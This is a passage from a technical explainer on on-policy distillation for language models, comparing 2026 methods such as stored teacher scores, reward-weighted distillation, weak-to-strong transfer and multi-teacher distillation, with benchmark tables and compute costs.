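| On-policy, first 2,048 tokens | 87.1% | 39.2% | 40.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 9.8 |
| On-policy, gradually longer | 86.9% | 44.0% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ | 53.0 |

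In math, the first two methods performed about equally well for similar compute, far from a 9-fold or 30-fold saving. On-policy distillation was clearly better on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, although the different teachers may explain part of that. It also took more than twice as long, because the student had to generate its answers during training. The FLOP count excludes the compute QwQ-32B used to generate its traces, which would add roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

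### Training on the beginning of each answer

The last two rows of the table show a further saving in compute. Zhang and colleagues found that the student and teacher disagreed most near the beginning of an answer, so they cut the student's answers short and trained it only on that part. Compared with training on full answers, a limit of 2,048 tokens used about a tenth of the compute and a fifteenth of the time, but lowered the AIME score by 5 points. Raising the limit by 256 tokens at every step nearly matched the results of full answers with 2.4 times less compute.

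The beginning of the answer seems to be the most useful part to train on. After 30 steps, a model trained on only the first 1,024 tokens scored 34.8% on AIME 2024, while models trained on equally long stretches from later in the answer scored 15.8 to 23.8%.

Training on only very short beginnings can harm a small student. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the first 256 to 1,024 tokens improved its math but cut its GPQA score from 11.2% to about 1%. That is far below guessing, so the student had probably stopped giving usable answers. With the gradually rising limit, it scored 23.6%. Zhang and colleagues report compute savings of 2 to 47 times, but the largest savings come with such losses.

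### Storing the teacher's scores

In standard on-policy distillation, the teacher has to run throughout training to score each new batch. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) avoids this by having the fine-tuned student generate all its answers before distillation begins. The teacher scores them once, and the software stores the teacher's log-probability for each token. During training, only the student's probabilities need to be recomputed.

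The math experiment used one answer of up to 4,096 tokens for each of 17,000 problems. At one number per token, that is at most 70 million numbers, or about 280 megabytes at four bytes each, far less than the teacher's full probabilities would need.

The answers are on-policy only at the start, since the student changes and its stored answers don't. Wu and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the student stays close to its starting point, and most of the gain comes within 50 steps. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher, they got these results:

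| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 63.7% | 51.7% | 44.7% | not reported |
| Then standard on-policy distillation | 68.5% | 59.0% | 47.3% | 120 |
| Then with stored scores | 69.9% | 59.2% | 49.5% | 30 |

The 30 hours consist of 10 for writing the answers, 4 for scoring them and 16 for training. With 32 attempts per problem, the margin of error on AIME is about 3 points, so the two distillation methods did about equally well in math.

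On-policy distillation works best if the same teacher writes the fine-tuning text and scores the student's answers. A student fine-tuned on one model's text picks up that model's habits, and a different teacher penalizes them even when they are harmless. If the student generates new answers during training, it can gradually adopt the new teacher's habits and get feedback on them, but stored answers reflect the old habits throughout.

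When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on text from Qwen3-32B but used QwQ-32B for scoring, the AIME score fell by 3.7 points with the standard method and by 6.8 with stored scores. But Thinking Machines still reached 70% with mismatched models, using text from QwQ-32B and scores from a Qwen3 model.

The 30 GPU hours cover only the last 6 points on AIME. The fine-tuning that brought the student to 63.7% ran for 3,000 steps of 128 sequences with up to 16,384 tokens each, or about 6.3 billion tokens. That is 40 times as many tokens as the distillation stage trained on, and processing them at the same speed would take about 640 GPU hours. By the usual rule of thumb, generating that much text with Qwen3-32B would take another 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than the fine-tuning itself. The 30 hours also exclude training the teacher and pre-training the student.

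### Combining the teacher's scores with rewards

On-policy distillation pulls the student toward the teacher even when an answer is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use correctness to decide whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and the teacher to decide which tokens in a good answer get the most credit. The student writes eight answers to each problem, and the method maximizes

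average over tokens of min(r × w × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × w × A)

A is the answer's advantage, or how far its grade is above or below the group's average. The ratio r compares the student's new probability for the token with its old one, and the clip function keeps it between 0.8 and 1.2, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The new part is the weight w. For an answer with a positive advantage, the software does the following:

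1. It divides the teacher's probability for each token by the student's.
2. It limits the result to between 1/3 and 3.
3. It divides all the results by their geometric mean, so that the weights multiply to one.

Suppose a correct answer has three tokens with ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The last ratio rises to 0.33, and dividing each ratio by their geometric mean of 0.55 gives weights of 1.82, 0.91 and 0.61. The answer still gets about its full reward, but the first token gets three times as much credit as the last.

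For all other answers, w is 1, so the teacher has no influence. Without this rule, the tokens that the teacher favors would get the largest penalties in wrong answers. Removing it lowered the students' scores by 6 to 9 points. The table shows averages over ten math tests. The teacher was Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning, which scored 59.0%.

| Student | Original | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning | Combined |
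|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 56.0% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion student | 31.7% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The combined method beat reinforcement learning by 1.6 to 3.1 points. The trained models may have improved on the originals partly because they finished more answers within the 8,192-token limit. Wang and colleagues measured 38.2% on AIME 2024 for the original Qwen3-4B, while Alibaba reported 73.8%.

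On-policy distillation alone did no better here than reinforcement learning, unlike in Alibaba's comparison. This may be because the teacher here had gone through reinforcement learning on the same 17,000 problems as the students, whereas Alibaba's teachers had gone through a much more extensive training program.

Each training step takes about as much compute as in reinforcement learning, because both methods run a second model over the answers. Reinforcement learning uses a fixed copy of the student, while distillation uses the teacher. With a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, distillation takes about 17% more compute per token by the usual rules of thumb. In practice, its steps soon took less time than those of ordinary reinforcement learning because the student's answers got shorter. These figures exclude the teacher's own reinforcement learning, which probably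 took nearly twice as much compute as the student's training.

The teacher's style matters for this method too. Wang and colleagues trained a second teacher to give shorter answers with the same accuracy. With this teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 56.9%, slightly below the score for reinforcement learning alone.

### Larger models and tasks other than math

Most of this evidence comes from students with at most 8 billion parameters working on math, but the importance of overlap has broader support. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, tested 17 pairs of teachers and students with 1.5 billion to 235 billion parameters. In 14 pairs, training on answers the original student had written in advance worked better than training on fresh answers the student wrote during training, and was up to 11.4 times as fast. Fresh answers helped only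 when the teacher and student overlapped heavily from the start.

Stored answers are less reliable when the model has to use tools. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, to answer questions by searching for information over several rounds. Fine-tuning gave an average score of 45.2 on five tests, where 100 means every answer matches the reference. Standard on-policy distillation raised the score to 48.4, but the stored-score method from *Lightning OPD* lowered it to 42.1.

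The teacher and student disagreed more on these tasks than in math, so training on the stored scores more often made a token less likely without identifying a better one. A student that keeps generating fresh answers eventually tries the alternatives, which are missing from the stored answers. To supply them, Sun and colleagues also stored the probabilities of other likely tokens at selected positions. The student then scored 49.5 after 13.8 GPU hours of training, compared with 146 GPU hours for the standard method. Even on this task, the student didn't need fresh answers once the stored feedback was detailed enough.

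## Students that surpass their teachers

Imitation alone can't improve a student that already matches its teacher's probabilities exactly, because it has no distillation loss left to reduce. There are partial exceptions. Some of Apple's larger students reached a lower loss than their teachers, and in pre-training even weak teachers helped students that also learned from real text. But when a student is already better than its teacher, imitation can make it worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student fell from 56.7% to about 50% on AIME 2024 after on-policy distillation from JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3%.

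Several methods from 2026 have produced students that outscore their teachers. The improvement comes mostly from reinforcement learning on either the teacher or the student, and distillation appears to save much less compute when that training is counted.

### Transferring what reinforcement learning changed

JustRL-1.5B still had something useful to pass on, because reinforcement learning had raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.5% to 51.3%. Feng and colleagues transferred this change without the rest of the small model's behavior. In their method, Direct On-Policy Distillation, the larger student writes answers, and two versions of the small model score each token:

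reward = ln(small model's probability after RL) − ln(small model's probability before RL)

A penalty of strength α keeps the student close to its own starting point. With ideal training, the student's probability for an answer would be proportional to

student's starting probability × (small model's probability after RL / before RL)^(1/α)

Suppose α is 1 and the next word follows "To get the speed from the distance and the time, we".

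| Next token | Small model before RL | Small model after RL | Ratio | Larger student before | Larger student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| divide | 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 70% | 71.6% |
| take | 20% | 30% | 1.50 | 20% | 25.6% |
| multiply | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 2.8% |

Copying the small model would leave the student's probability for "multiply" at 10%. Applying the ratio cuts it to 2.8%, because reinforcement learning had made that word a third as likely in the small model.

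The ratio can serve as a reward because of a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalizes moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the logarithm of the ratio equals the original reward, up to a scale factor and a per-question constant. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, and many don't use such a penalty.

The ratio is also unreliable on text that the small model would rarely write. Feng and colleagues therefore limited the student's training answers to about 2,000 tokens. After 40 steps, a student trained with this limit averaged 48.8% on the two AIME tests, compared with 45.6% for one trained on 6,000-token answers.

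| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion student | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

All three students finished above JustRL-1.5B, but the two larger ones had started above it. With a stronger small model, QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, the 1.7-billion and 7-billion-parameter students also improved, to 59.0% and 61.2% on AIME 2024, well below that model's 72.5%.

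### The cost of the small model's training

The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 chips, or 32 GPU hours. Feng and colleagues compare this with the Polaris project, which reached a similar score by running reinforcement learning directly on Qwen3-1.7B. Polaris used 32 A100s for at least a week, or more than 5,000 GPU hours. However, the 32 GPU hours for the transfer don't include the reinforcement learning that produced JustRL-1.5B.

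A second experiment includes this cost. The researchers ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which took about 160 hours on 32 A100s, and transferred the change to the 7-billion-parameter student. Reinforcement learning directly on the larger model took about 320 hours. If that run also used 32 A100s, it took 10,240 GPU hours, about twice the 5,152 for the transfer approach. Transfers from small-model checkpoints after 600 or more steps also produced higher AIME 2025 scores than direct training did in a similar amount of time.

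The saving grows when several students share the same small model, as they did with JustRL-1.5B. But direct reinforcement learning can reach a higher score. Skywork's version of the same 7-billion-parameter student reached 70.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.1% here.

The method did poorly in a later test by Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), who used it in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* to transfer changes from 4-billion-parameter models to 8-billion-parameter ones. Averaged over AIME 2024 and two kinds of puzzle, the students scored 37.8%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.0% for the teachers. The settings may explain part of the gap. Park and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, used the published settings without tuning them for the new models, and Feng and colleagues had found that the best penalty strength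 varies between pairs of models. A related method, which trains the student to match its own starting probabilities multiplied by the ratio, averaged 49.2%.

### Going further in the teacher's direction

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, continued the teacher's change past the point where the teacher stopped. In their main experiments, the teacher was a copy of the student after reinforcement learning. They show that ordinary on-policy distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the log-ratio between the teacher and the starting model as its reward, and a penalty of equal weight for moving away from that starting model. Multiplying the reward by a factor greater than 1 gives the student a new target:

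ln(target) = ln(teacher) + (factor − 1) × [ln(teacher) − ln(starting model)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. If the small model in the earlier example were the starting model, a factor of 1.25 would raise the probability of "take" from 20% to 32%, above the teacher's 30%. The probability of "multiply" would fall from 30% to 7%, below the teacher's 10%.

The researchers used Qwen3-4B with reasoning off and trained separate teachers for math and programming. They tried several factors, and 1.25 worked best, while 1.5 could make training unstable. The table shows averages over four math competitions and three programming tests. The first two columns use teachers trained for 500 steps of reinforcement learning in math and 300 in programming, and the last two use teachers trained for 1,200 steps.

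| Model | Math | Programming | Math, longer-trained teacher | Programming, longer-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% | 51.9% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5% | 60.8% | 51.7% | 62.9% |
| With a factor of 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% | 52.2% | 64.3% |

The student's lead in math shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 when the teacher had trained for longer. The margin of error on each math average is about 1.6 points, so the smaller lead could easily be chance. Answer length kept rising with the factor, so part of the gain may also come from longer answers, which take more compute.

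For the first math teacher, reinforcement learning used 512,000 answers, and distillation used another 51,200. Distillation was a better use of compute than a little more reinforcement learning, because training the teacher for 100 more steps used 102,400 answers and added only 0.9 points. But the teacher trained for 1,200 steps scored almost 6 points higher than the first teacher, a much larger gain than extrapolation gave.

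Extrapolation also helped students learn from a larger teacher, but they didn't surpass it. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged 59.7% in math. A 4-billion-parameter student reached 45.3% with extrapolation and 42.6% with ordinary on-policy distillation. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the scores were 25.4% and 23.1%.

### A teacher that speeds up the student's own learning

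On-Policy Reverse Distillation, the method that Park and colleagues proposed, doesn't ask the student to match any target set by the teacher. The student learns by reinforcement learning, with a checker grading its answers, and the teacher only changes the size of some updates. For each token, the software does the following:

1. It computes the change to the student's logits that ordinary reinforcement learning would make.
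2. It finds the direction in which reinforcement learning had moved the teacher's logits.
3. It strengthens the part of the student's change that lies along that direction, usually by half, and leaves the rest alone.

If the student's change has a size of 2 along the teacher's direction and 1 at right angles to it, the method increases the first to 3 and leaves the second at 1. If the student's rewards push it in the opposite direction, −2 becomes −3, so the method can also speed up a move away from the teacher. This second kind of boost starts at zero and grows over the first 30 to 75 updates, because a weak student's early rewards are a poor guide to individual tokens.

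The last three columns of the table show the student's average score across five points during training, so they reflect both how fast it learned and how good it became.

| Student | Task | Teacher's size | Student at start | Teacher | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation | Reverse distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Math | 4 billion | 26.0% | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 51.9% |
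| Qwen3-8B-Base | Math | 4 billion | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.9% | 20.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Four kinds of puzzle | 4 billion | 5.0% | 44.7% | 41.8% | 42.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Programming | 8 billion | 27.7% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 8 billion | 10.0% | 52.3% | 18.9% | 29.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Knights & Knaves | 8 billion | 5.0% | 64.5% | 20.6% | 20.2% | 49.4% |

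The first row probably overstates the benefit in math. Qwen3-8B can already reason at length, and Park and colleagues warn that longer answers can bring back that behavior even when reasoning is switched off. With the base model, the lead over reinforcement learning falls from 12.5 points to 3.4.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where a student with 0.6 billion parameters finished training with a higher score than its 8-billion-parameter teacher's 64.5%. The test was Knights & Knaves, a puzzle in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. However, the teacher's training had stopped after only 105 updates. In another experiment, reverse distillation took an 8-billion-parameter student to about 88% on the same puzzle, so the small student did not surpass the best that a model of its teacher's size could do. The test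 also has only 200 puzzles, so the teacher's score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

The method needs a student that sometimes succeeds. When Park and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B-Base on this puzzle, most of its answers were invalid and received the same reward, so there was usually no update to strengthen. The method stayed below 20%, while ordinary on-policy distillation reached 40.5%.

### Counting both rounds of reinforcement learning

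Reverse distillation reached the teacher's level in 33 to 67% fewer updates than reinforcement learning alone, and each run took only 11.9% more time. Those figures exclude the teacher's training. In the math and puzzle experiments with 8-billion-parameter students, the teachers were half the student's size and had mostly trained for 75 or 105 updates. If batches and answer lengths were similar, training the teacher took as much compute as 38 to 53 updates of the student, or about a quarter to a third of the student's 150-update run. If the teacher is used for only one student, this could cancel much of the saving.

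The compute comparison is far less favorable for the 0.6-billion-parameter student. By the same reasoning, training its teacher took as much compute as about 1,400 student updates. Scoring each answer with the teacher's two versions also takes nearly seven times as much compute as writing the answer and training the student on it. The method therefore makes sense for such a small student only if the teacher already exists.

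### Several specialists in one student

A large model needs skills in many areas, but reinforcement learning in one can weaken its skills in another. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation trains a separate specialist for each area and then combines them. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Xiaomi fine-tuned one model on general data and used reinforcement learning to train copies of it in areas such as math, programming and tool use. The original fine-tuned model then answered questions from all areas, and the specialist in each question's area scored every token of the answer.

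| Test | Student before | Specialist teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| HMMT 2025, a harder math competition | 76.9% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| IFBench, following instructions | 55.4% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 67.8% | 74.2% | 73.4% |
| τ²-Bench, using tools | 75.9% | 79.6% | 80.3% |
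| τ²-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7% | 95.0% | 95.3% |

Xiaomi's student model beat its specialist teachers on five of the seven tests, but the average difference across all seven is only 0.1 points. The result is useful because one model nearly equals all the specialists. The student's small leads may not come from distillation, since Xiaomi by default adds an ordinary reinforcement learning reward to the teacher's scores, according to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

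Ma and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, covering math, instruction following and software engineering. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the student's starting level and 1 is the specialists' level. Multi-teacher distillation scored 0.94, compared with 0.88 for reinforcement learning on all three areas together and 0.82 for fine-tuning on the specialists' answers.

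The distillation stage needed far fewer answers than joint reinforcement learning, but training the specialists took roughly 500,000 answers, which removes the saving. A developer gets better results and can train the specialists in parallel, but doesn't save compute overall.

A shared starting point seems to matter more than the teacher's strength. When Ma and colleagues replaced the math specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, below its starting score of 54.5%. With another version of the loss, it fell to 0.4%. For specialists with different origins, *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) transfers each teacher's change from its own starting point instead of its final probabilities. Feng and colleagues did the same with one teacher. In the paper's English and math experiment, this method took 28 H100 hours to pass the best score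 of ordinary multi-teacher distillation, which the ordinary method took about 43 hours to reach. Song and Zheng point out that the two methods have the same target when the teachers and student share a starting point.

In smaller experiments, students have had more trouble matching all the specialists at once. In *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026), a standard version of the method recovered only 83% of the specialists' gains in a 4-billion-parameter student and 81% in a 1.7-billion-parameter one after 100 steps. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that the remaining gap varied widely across areas, even when every question went to the right teacher. An area with longer answers contributes more tokens and so has more influence on each update.

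Several other developers use the method, including DeepSeek for V4 and Moonshot for Kimi K3, according to *MOPD-Router* (2026). *GLM-5* (2026) describes a related use, with earlier versions of the same model as teachers. GLM-5 went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, each of which could weaken skills learned in previous rounds. In a final stage, the model answered questions from those rounds, and the version from the end of each round scored the answers to that round's questions. The aim was to recover lost skills, much as Thinking Machines had restored Qwen3-8B's ability to follow instructions.

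### Outside the trained tasks

Most students that surpassed their teachers did so on the kind of task both had trained on. Feng and colleagues tested math transfer on AIME, and Park and colleagues tested each puzzle student on new examples of the same puzzle. These results don't show that the students reason better than their teachers in general.

In a second round of training, Ma and colleagues trained new math and instruction-following specialists from the combined student and distilled them back into it, leaving out software engineering. The student's AIME 2025 score rose from 51.5% to 53.4% and its IFBench score from 77.9% to 79.8%, while its software engineering score stayed at about 50%, which suggests that the new skills neither helped nor harmed it. Reinforcement learning can have broader effects at a larger scale. Xiaomi found that training MiMo-V2-Flash on about 120,000 software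 environments also improved its math and general reasoning, so distilling a specialist may improve a student in more than the specialist's own subject.
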